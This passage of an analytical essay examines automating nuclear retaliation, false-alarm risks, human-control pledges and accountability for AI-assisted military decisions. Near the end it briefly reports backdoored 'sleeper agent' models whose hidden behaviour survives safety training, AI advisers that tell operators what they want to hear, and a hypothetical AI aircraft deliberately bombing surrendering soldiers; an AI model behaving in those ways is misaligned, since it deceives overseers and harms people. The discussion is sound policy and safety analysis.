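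He also suggests "letters of last resort", which British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A leader can use a letter to decide the response in advance without a machine. The commander has time to listen for signs of life from home and can still question whether the letter's conditions have been met.

American submarines would need more than a letter, because the codes that unlock their weapons normally arrive with the launch order. Keeping those codes on board would make an unauthorised launch easier, but the navy could limit that risk with rules requiring several officers to act together. An automated system would also need the codes stored in its computers.

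Jordan Schneider, who hosted ChinaTalk's discussion of nuclear weapons and AI, asked how far down the authority should pass if Washington disappeared, perhaps to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. He was not much reassured by the idea that a person would make the final decision. A surviving colonel might decide badly, but can at least ask another base whether Washington is still there.

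### One false alarm

The third premise exaggerates how certain retaliation has to be. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from a first strike, and retaliation, with probability r, would cost C. On a simple calculation, the attack makes no sense if

r > G / C

If retaliation would do a hundred times as much harm as the attacker hoped to gain, a 1% chance of it would be enough to deter. Real leaders do not calculate this precisely, and a desperate one might ignore the odds. Still, raising the chance of retaliation from 95% to 100% would deter only an attacker who was willing to accept a 95% chance of destruction.

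This small gain comes with the risk of a false launch. If a single warning system gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, as assumed earlier, thirty days in automatic mode would carry a 0.3% chance of a mistaken nuclear launch. If a crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the chance would be about 3%. Switching to automatic mode would make nuclear war less likely only if it reduced the chance of a deliberate attack by more than the chance of a false launch. A second sensor would lower these figures, but gliders weaken the radar confirmation that US officers now rely on.

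A person who receives a false alarm can still decide not to launch, but a machine with the authority to retaliate could launch missiles that nobody can recall. By the threshold rule, a state with safe submarines should be about 99% sure of an attack before it launches, and nobody could check whether a machine's estimate of 99% was accurate.

A crisis would also make the data less reliable. O'Brien expects an adversary to flood sensors with misleading information before fighting begins. Once it began, the adversary might attack satellites and communications links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A machine that treated the loss of data as a sign of nuclear attack might launch after a conventional strike on a satellite station, while one that ignored the loss might fail to retaliate after a real nuclear attack.

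Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but acknowledge that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien adds that a Go player always knows where the stones are, but a commander in a nuclear crisis may not know which of his own bases still exist.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike but could not launch weapons. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

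AI may still be useful in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. O'Brien thinks software that linked such evidence immediately would make crises safer, provided people made the decisions.

General Shanahan took a similar position in 2019, when he told a conference that nobody was keener on military AI than he was, except in nuclear command and control. Klare reports that Shanahan answered "No. We do not" to the claim that America needed a dead hand.

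### States with fewer places to hide

The second-strike objection holds only if some nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or help build a missile defence that stopped any surviving missiles. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if the AI were far more intelligent than people.

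An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. Suppose eight are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each. It would destroy all eight with probability

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

and so would face retaliation more often than not. A new sensor that made the oceans transparent would break the assumption of independence, because one discovery would expose the whole fleet. Even then, a government could build more mobile missiles or keep bombers in the air. Automation would help only if the machine could reliably detect the attack before the weapons were lost.

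Other nuclear states have retaliatory forces that are easier to destroy. Britain normally has a single missile submarine on patrol. If an attacker had the same 90% chance of destroying it, Britain would have only a 10% chance of retaliating from the sea. Pakistan and North Korea depend mainly on land-based launchers, which a stronger enemy may be able to find.

If such a state waits to launch, it may lose the ability to launch at all. If losing its deterrent were as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, the confidence that an attack is real needed to justify launching would fall from about 99% to 50%. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, despite several governments' promises to keep people in control. In the introduction to its discussion, ChinaTalk takes the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and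 the United States does not.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. It does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike.

The states with the strongest reason to automate are often the least able to do it safely. A country with few submarines may also have few warning satellites, so its machine would have to base its decision on less evidence. Giving officers launch authority in advance, or hiding missiles better, would provide some of the same protection with less risk that a faulty sensor would cause a launch. A government might still choose the machine if it feared its own officers more than a faulty sensor.

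### Automation to make a threat believable

A leader might automate nuclear weapons even with plenty of time to decide. Suppose Russia invades a NATO member and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. If a machine controlled Russia's response, the Russian leader's fear of retaliation could no longer prevent a launch.

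This argument goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. On this argument, a machine replaces a person because he might sensibly change his mind, rather than because he is too slow, as in the argument from speed.

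Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments set during an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the weapons, and in the other, an AI system would launch at least one if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

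The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. About half read each form of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament (MPs) read both forms of the threat in this milder wording, in random order.

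| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Lower, not significant | Lower, by about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

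In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled. Automation did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia, or how much they supported military spending or nuclear disarmament. Explicit threats of both kinds moved these opinions in directions Russia would not want.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought Russia about equally likely to carry out an explicit threat whether or not it was automated, at just under 40%, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was involved, MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

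The result may also be fragile. On the full seven-point scale, automation reduced the MPs' willingness to defy Russia by only 0.18 points. The reported p-value was about 0.04, apparently from a test for an effect only in the predicted direction. Testing in both directions would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The nine-point difference in the table, which divides MPs into supporters and others, would still be statistically significant if tested in both directions.

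Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), which introduces the study to a wider audience, states more simply that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for the public but not for the MPs, who are closer to the people who would make the decision.

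Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. This gave Russia an advantage that a real government would struggle to obtain. A real leader would want the enemy to believe nobody could stop the machine, while secretly keeping a way to stop it. An enemy who suspected this would have no more reason to believe the automated threat than an ordinary one.

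These experiments offer little support for an American dead hand. They concern threats to use nuclear weapons first over a conventional war, which are hard to believe. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings do not mean states should build such systems, but they worry that an aggressor might.

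### Two machines watching each other

If one nuclear power automated its response, its rivals would have to consider what their own systems would do next. Klare reports Paul Scharre's warning about a "flash war", in which one country's computers misread a rival's movements as preparation for an attack and order preparations of their own. The rival's computers detect these and do the same.

A comparable case is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices fell by about a tenth within minutes. No single program had to be badly designed for this to happen.

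A simple model shows why testing one system alone is not enough. Suppose country A's system raises its alert by 0.8 steps for every step that country B takes, while B's system rises by 1.5 steps for every step of A's. Each full exchange multiplies the original alarm by

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

After ten exchanges, the alarm is about six times as large. If B's figure were 1.1, the multiplier would be 0.88 and the alarm would fade. A's engineers could build a system that always responds by less than the provocation and still help start a war, because the outcome also depends on B's figure, which B keeps secret.

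People can also cause such a spiral, as American officials feared after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But human exchanges take hours, which gives someone time to make a phone call, while the machines might complete ten exchanges before anyone had understood the first.

The spiral could begin in a conventional war. The Pentagon is connecting its conventional forces through a network that uses AI to combine sensor data and recommend targets. In March 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that this network and nuclear command and control had to overlap "to a great extent". An error in interpreting a conventional battle could then affect nuclear warning assessments, even if no machine had authority over nuclear weapons.

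Automating retaliation on both sides would also combine their risks of error. If each system had a 0.3% chance of a false launch during a thirty-day crisis, the chance that at least one would launch falsely would be about 0.6%. The other system would then detect a real attack and retaliate as designed.

Scharre recommends something like the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast. An exchange can halt everyone at once because it runs the market. No one controls both sides' nuclear forces, so each government would have to stop its own machine without knowing whether the other had stopped. For nuclear weapons, Scharre wants the breaker to require authenticated human approval before a launch. That would prevent a flash war from becoming a nuclear one, but the machine could no longer launch automatically.

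## What human control would have to mean

Most nuclear-armed governments have already promised something close to Scharre's rule that a person must approve any launch. The fifth premise is that human control fails when a response must be very fast. A promise of human approval does little to answer that premise if the person only has time to approve.

### What governments have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They made this pledge in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only two other nuclear powers, Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes the pledge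 and most of the later ones.

Shanahan notes that the joint paper did not mention AI. Two months earlier, Britain had promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. The State Department put the joint paper's wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but Shanahan points out that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

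The agreement with China is narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to want a machine to make that decision. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, told War on the Rocks that it was a valuable first step. The statement may help later negotiators, but it did not oblige either country to change anything.

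The US Congress made a similar principle national policy in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 states that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration told NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions.

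The new promise omits the words "all actions critical to", which the Biden administration used in both its 2022 policy and the joint paper. Read literally, the old wording required human involvement in every critical step, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The drafters may not have intended any difference, and the Arms Control Association treats the 2026 promise as a reaffirmation.

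Russia reported to the same NPT conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's leaders. But it opposes putting terms like "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and to keep the relevant weapons under control.

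India has promised human control over nuclear decisions, and The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports that India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026. Pakistan also supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no such commitment from Israel or North Korea, and North Korea's nuclear law provides for an automatic strike.

### Votes at the United Nations

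On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

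The United Nations record shows 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted no. Most of these governments say they already do what the resolution demands, yet they declined to support it even though General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

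They may have had reasons unrelated to AI. The resolution calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for a government that relies on nuclear deterrence. The United States also distrusts international rules on AI. It voted against a broader resolution on military AI, warning that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

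The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to five and led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Jiji Press (2026), in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, reports that the NPT conference had ended in May without consensus.

Separate talks on autonomous weapons also produced no binding rules. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. In November the conference agreed only to more discussions within two years.

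In December, the 75 countries that had ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. None of the nuclear-armed states attended the meeting, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

### What the promises leave open

The main commitments compare as follows:

| Commitment | Covers the launch decision? | Covers the warning and advice? | Sets a minimum time or an independent check? |
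|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | No |
| US and China, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US law, section 1638 | Yes, carrying it out | No | No |
| US report to the NPT, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian report to the NPT, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within nuclear command systems | No |

Suppose software classifies a signal as a glider attack with 92% confidence and shows the president one strike option, with two minutes to decide. If the president approves it, a human has made the decision, as the US-China statement requires. The 2022 joint promise is stricter because it also covers steps critical to informing the president, which surely include classifying the signal. But it does not specify what a person has to do about the classification, so a warning officer who only watched it appear on a screen might count as involved.

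The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. It is much less clear what the phrase would mean for an officer who passes on a probability she cannot check.

It is also hard to say where "informing" begins. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that a huge number of other networks feed or could feed them. An analyst who asked a chatbot to summarise intelligence about Russian troop movements might not consider this a nuclear task, but the summary could affect what the president believed a week later.

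The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has a similar gap. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks a commander's options. They argue that such software limits a decision before the person starts to make it, and they want the Pentagon to extend the directive to cover it.

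The directive already allows a good deal of delegation in missile defence. Its 2023 version exempts certain weapons from an extra review by senior officials if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A ship's gun easily fits this description, but an interceptor in orbit that attacks rockets over another country probably does not.

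The Arms Control Association found no active discussions in July 2026 among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. That August, its director called the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

### Five conditions and a two-minute deadline

Russia has a point about the lack of a definition. A useful one would describe what the person must be able to do. A person controls a response to the extent that she:

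1. has time to assess the evidence as well as to approve the response;
2. can consult a source whose errors are independent of the system's;
3. knows where the system is likely to fail;
4. can refuse, without her refusal or silence setting off the response anyway;
5. can stop the response before it does irreversible harm.

The president in the example above has two minutes. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to explain the warning, 15 to describe the strike option, and 20 to read out and check the code that proves her identity. She has 55 seconds left, which is enough for about 140 words of conversation at a normal speaking rate but too little for anyone to assess a nuclear attack.

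She could ask whether anyone had reached the same conclusion without the software. She would learn something important from a yes, but a no would be harder to interpret because the gliders might not have come into radar view yet. She would have to know the system's weaknesses from earlier briefings, since 55 seconds is too short to explain what "92%" means for an event that has never happened.

The president can legally reject the system's recommendation, but doing so is harder when the screen shows only one plan and the alternative looks like doing nothing. Designers could list "wait" beside the strike option and state which forces would probably survive the attack. They should also make sure that nothing launches if the president fails to answer.

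Nobody can recall a missile, so the president loses the power to stop a missile strike at launch, however long she has had to think. If she sent bombers instead, she would keep that power for longer because she could call them back in flight.

She therefore has far more control over refusing than over launching. She needs good evidence that the attack is real to launch responsibly, but to refuse she only needs to know that the country can safely wait, which she can work out months earlier. A leader whose country would lose its whole deterrent by waiting has no safe choice, and with two minutes to decide would have little real control over either decision.

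An interceptor crew has even less time but may meet more of the conditions. Its commanders can study the system's failures before a battle and limit what the system may attack, and the crew can switch off automatic fire between shots. In missile defence, human control probably depends more on this preparation than on a person approving each shot.

### Is human review a fiction or a handicap?

The Cipher Brief argues that an organisation in which a person makes the decision cannot act faster than that person, however quickly its software gathers and interprets the data. It also suggests that some human review has become a reassuring pretence.

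The article's main evidence comes from cyberattacks. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits several days for someone to approve a repair may well be too late. The article calls decisions about lethal weapons harder and does not recommend rushing to full autonomy for them.

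Perry World House gives an example where intervention by a skilled person makes things worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because a computer sets the best take-off angle more reliably than they can. The pilot watches and remains responsible, but under the flight manual she should try to stay "out of the loop".

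The Navy can trust the computer because pilots have made many catapult launches and engineers know the outcome of each. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear attacks. An interceptor system falls somewhere in between, since there are test results and perhaps records from regional wars.

Whether a hurried reviewer helps also depends on which mistakes she makes and how much they cost. Take the earlier warning system, whose alarms are real 9% of the time, and suppose a machine recommends acting on every alarm. A reviewer with little time stops 5% of the responses to false alarms but also blocks 1% of the responses to real attacks. With F as the cost of acting on a false alarm and M as the cost of failing to act in a real attack, her average effect per alarm is:

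- harm prevented = 0.91 × 0.05 × F
- harm caused = 0.09 × 0.01 × M

The invented costs used earlier give these results:

| Response | F | M | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing an interceptor | 1 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.9 |
| Nuclear retaliation before impact | 1,000 | 10 | 45.5 | 0.009 |

For interceptors, the reviewer does about twenty times more harm than good, even without counting the time she takes, so the critics are right in this case. But the result changes if a mistaken shot is more than about twenty times as bad as a wasted interceptor, as it would be if the target might be an airliner.

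In decisions about retaliation, the same reviewer prevents about 5,000 times as much harm as she causes, so removing her because she is slow and usually wrong would be a serious mistake. Relying on her would also be a mistake, because she still approves 95% of the launches that false alarms would trigger. A government that called this human control would be maintaining the kind of fiction The Cipher Brief describes.

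The racing argument is weaker for nuclear retaliation than for cyber defence, because a country whose submarines survive an attack can still retaliate the next day, whereas a company that repairs its software a day late may already have lost its data. The argument is stronger for a country that could lose its weapons by waiting.

### Making the decision better

Of the remedies meant to improve what people do with the few minutes they have, separate evidence channels have the best support. One team could assess the satellite data and another the radar data, using different software, and neither would see the other's conclusion until both had reported. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how useful independent evidence can be.

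Duplicate staff and software would cost money, and the teams would miss more real attacks if both had to agree, especially early in a glider attack. Sensors on US navigation satellites provide a different kind of evidence by detecting nuclear explosions, but only after a warhead has gone off.

As an easier measure, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president could then find out whether several advisers had relied on the same program. But people would soon ignore the disclosure if nearly every document carried the same label, so a useful one would have to state which conclusions depended on the AI and who had checked them.

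Displaying uncertainty is also easy. A screen could show how many similar alarms the system had raised before, how many of those had been false, and which sensors had not yet reported. This would probably help more than a figure like "92%", which suggests a precision that nobody can verify for a nuclear attack. Evidence that such displays help is limited. The West Point cadets responded to uninformative claims about testing, so a misleading display might be worse than none.

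Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. Testers and investigators could use these records to find faults, but a president with 55 seconds could not read them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may tell its operators what they want to hear, and a fluent explanation from such a system could make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Dissent might work better if officers rehearsed it. One person on the conference call could be assigned to give the best reason to think the alarm was false, as Petrov did unprompted in 1983. This would take perhaps 15 of the president's 55 seconds. The objection might also become a ritual if everyone knew the officer had to make it. Petrov's reasoning caught a false alarm, but one success is not enough to show how often an assigned dissenter would be right.

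Training can teach people the system's limits before they need to know them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend it for operators, commanders and technical staff. The president may need it most, and would have to spend several hours a year in exercises. Some exercises should end with the discovery that the warning was false, or presidents may learn that they are expected to respond to a warning by choosing a strike. The West Point comparison is only weak evidence that training helps.

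Testing can measure whether people are exercising control. If examiners planted 100 false alarms in exercises and operators rejected 60, commanders would know the rejection rate in those conditions to within about ten percentage points. Operators might behave differently in a real attack. Realistic tests can also be mistaken for real attacks, as in the false alarm of 1979, so a safe testing programme would need a budget for separate computers.

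A clean test record for the software would also be weaker evidence against sabotage than against ordinary faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", AI models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular signal appears. Researchers have found that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.

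Perry World House is more optimistic that armed forces can manage these problems, because few companies have as much control over how their people train and work. This is a good reason to expect improvement among interceptor crews, who can practise often and learn from real engagements. It doesn't extend to presidents, because the armed forces cannot require them to attend exercises.

### Giving people more time

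Ending launch on warning would give a US president far more time than any improvement in software would. The president could order the forces not to launch until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack, which would extend the deadline for a decision from minutes to hours or days. The order would not require a treaty or an adversary's consent.

The main drawback is that an attack might destroy the roughly 400 missiles that the United States keeps in silos. An adversary that expected the missiles to stay in their silos might also find an attack more attractive, although it would still face the submarines. A future president could reverse the order, and other governments would have trouble verifying it, but the order would benefit the president's own decision even if no one else believed it.

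De-alerting goes further by making weapons physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. The Tribune reports that since 1998 India has proposed a UN resolution calling for this. De-alerting would prevent a hasty launch even by a leader who wanted one. In a crisis, however, both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and each could mistake the other's work for preparation to attack. A policy against launch on warning avoids this race because the missiles stay ready.

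The evidence for either measure is indirect, because nobody can observe how many nuclear wars a policy prevented. But past false alarms show that the danger they address is real. The Pentagon's current nuclear review could also reduce the pressure to launch early. According to the Arms Control Association, which cites NBC News, the official in charge wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the aim of destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. That aim favors striking quickly, because a strike cannot destroy missiles that have already been launched. But the same official wants more options for regional nuclear war, which could also leave leaders little time to decide.

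Forces that can survive an attack make it easier to give up launch on warning, but they are expensive. The US Navy expects to pay well over $100 billion for its next twelve missile submarines. Mobile launchers, backup communications and protected command posts cost less individually, but a country needs a combination of them, because a surviving submarine is of little use for retaliation if nobody can send it an order.

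Giving one country more time to decide can leave another with less. A missile submarine hidden in distant waters allows its own government to wait before responding, but if it patrols close to an adversary's coast, the adversary would have only a few minutes of warning. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to keep missile submarines away from each other's coasts, but proving compliance would require them to reveal something about where the submarines were.

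Hotlines are cheap by comparison. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, set up after messages had travelled slowly between them during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline could help a government explain a stray missile or an accidental launch, if the government chose to use it. India reportedly did not alert Pakistan when it accidentally fired a BrahMos missile in 2022, even though the two armies had a hotline.

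In a large attack, a call would help much less. An adversary that had launched the missiles could deny it, and two minutes is barely enough time to get the right person on the line. Shanahan also warns that an enemy could fabricate audio or video of a leader, so hotlines now need a reliable and preferably quick way to verify who is speaking.

Advance notice of missile launches prevents some false alarms. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. Governments could extend these agreements to all hypersonic missiles and would give up little besides the secrecy of their test dates.

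Sending launch notices directly to the warning centres would reduce the risk of another false alarm like the one in 1995, when Norway's notice never reached the radar crews. An accidental launch would come without notice, and an attacker could send a false notice, so warning teams would still have to track the missile.

Limits on hypersonic weapons would help most if they restricted where countries station the missiles. Banning intercontinental gliders would give a US president only about three more minutes in the earlier example, and the attacker could still use ballistic missiles from nearby submarines. A limit on missiles stationed within about 2,000 km of another nuclear power would help more, especially if it covered ballistic missiles too.

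The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. These included the American Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could reach them from West Germany within minutes. The treaty shows that governments can give up fast missiles in exchange for more warning and can inspect each other to check compliance. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. China, which was never a party, had meanwhile built many such missiles.

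A new agreement would have to include China and would probably leave out missiles on ships and aircraft, which are harder to count. It would also require countries to give up conventional weapons that their armed forces value. A ban on nuclear warheads for certain regional missiles might be easier to accept, but inspectors would need to examine the missiles closely, and a defender might not trust the ban in a war. Neither measure looks likely soon, given how little governments agreed on in 2026.

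A president whose nuclear forces can survive an attack could end the most dangerous deadline by deciding in peacetime not to launch on a warning alone. That decision would not give interceptor crews more time, because they would still have to hit a missile before it lands. Earlier satellite tracking or fewer missiles based nearby would give them more time, but the president does not have to wait for either.

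## Who answers for a delegated response

According to the fifth premise, accountability also fails when human control does, because no person can fairly answer for what a machine did. But people can answer for a disaster in several ways. One person may have caused it, another may deserve the blame, and a third may have to resign.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means only having helped to bring something about. In 1980 the Pentagon suspected that a 46-cent chip had caused false alarms. The chip may have been causally responsible for them, but it could not be morally to blame. A person deserves moral blame if she did wrong and had enough knowledge and freedom to act otherwise.

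Legal liability means a court or other authority can impose a consequence, such as prison for a person or compensation from a state. It does not always require blame, since some laws make a company pay for harm it took every care to prevent. Political answerability is the duty to explain a decision to a parliament or the public and accept the consequences. It can also apply without blame, as when a defence minister resigns over an accident she could not have prevented.

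Those who cause deaths or pay compensation for them are often not held legally responsible. The crew of the *Vincennes* caused the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but it did not accept legal liability, and no court ever convicted a member of the crew.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine's action for which, it is argued, no person can fairly answer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the idea its name. His argument has four steps:

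1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results if it works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither of them could predict.
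4. Neither of them then had enough control, so neither can fairly answer.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or that works too fast for them. Both conditions could apply to an officer who receives an AI warning of a glider.

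The third step is weaker for a warning system that engineers train, test and then leave unchanged. The engineers still cannot predict every output, but they know that some will be wrong. Matthias argues that such knowledge cannot settle who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that does not guarantee against errors. This seems mistaken, because people often answer for risks whose results they could not predict in detail. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not have known which one he would hit.

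Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He reasoned as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. This is the least that respect for the enemy requires.
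2. The programmers do not answer if they warned the buyer of the danger, or if the machine's choice came from its own experience rather than their design.
3. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did, so it would be unfair to blame her.
4. The machine cannot answer, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

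Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of his time were more like artillery, whose users answer for shells that land off target. He thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. But he expected weapons to become so fast that armies would have to drop that requirement, which is an early version of the argument from speed.

Sparrow's main example is a deliberate bombing, so it does not fit a misclassified missile well. A program that mistakes one warhead for another has not chosen its own aims and is closer to a shell that misses. Sparrow also described a more relevant case, in which a fighter pilot destroys a target because an AI display has labelled it hostile. He asked whether the pilot could still be responsible if the label was wrong, but did not settle the question.

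### People who field the machine

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They say its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it is negligence.

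"Reliance on AI and Delegation of Military Responses under Hypersonic Attack" proposes dividing responsibility for a weapon as people do for a bridge. A regulator decides how reliable the bridge must be and under what conditions, which the paper calls its "tolerance level". The engineer has to build it to that standard, and drivers have to obey the posted limits. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

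Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths from autonomous weapons would be like those in the flood. They think this is tolerable if the machines put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

This works fairly well for interceptors, since engineers can measure how often these systems make mistakes. But the comparison has to cover the total risk. If a machine is half as likely as a human crew to mistake any given airliner for a missile, but commanders leave it switched on for ten times as many flights, the total risk to passengers is five times as high.

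Testing works badly for a program that has to recognise nuclear warheads. To be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 conventional gliders as nuclear, testers would need to see it classify about 3,000 conventional gliders in a row without an error. No country could run that test. A government that used the program anyway could hardly excuse a mistake as an unforeseeable accident, because it would have relied on a program that nobody had shown to be competent.

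Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

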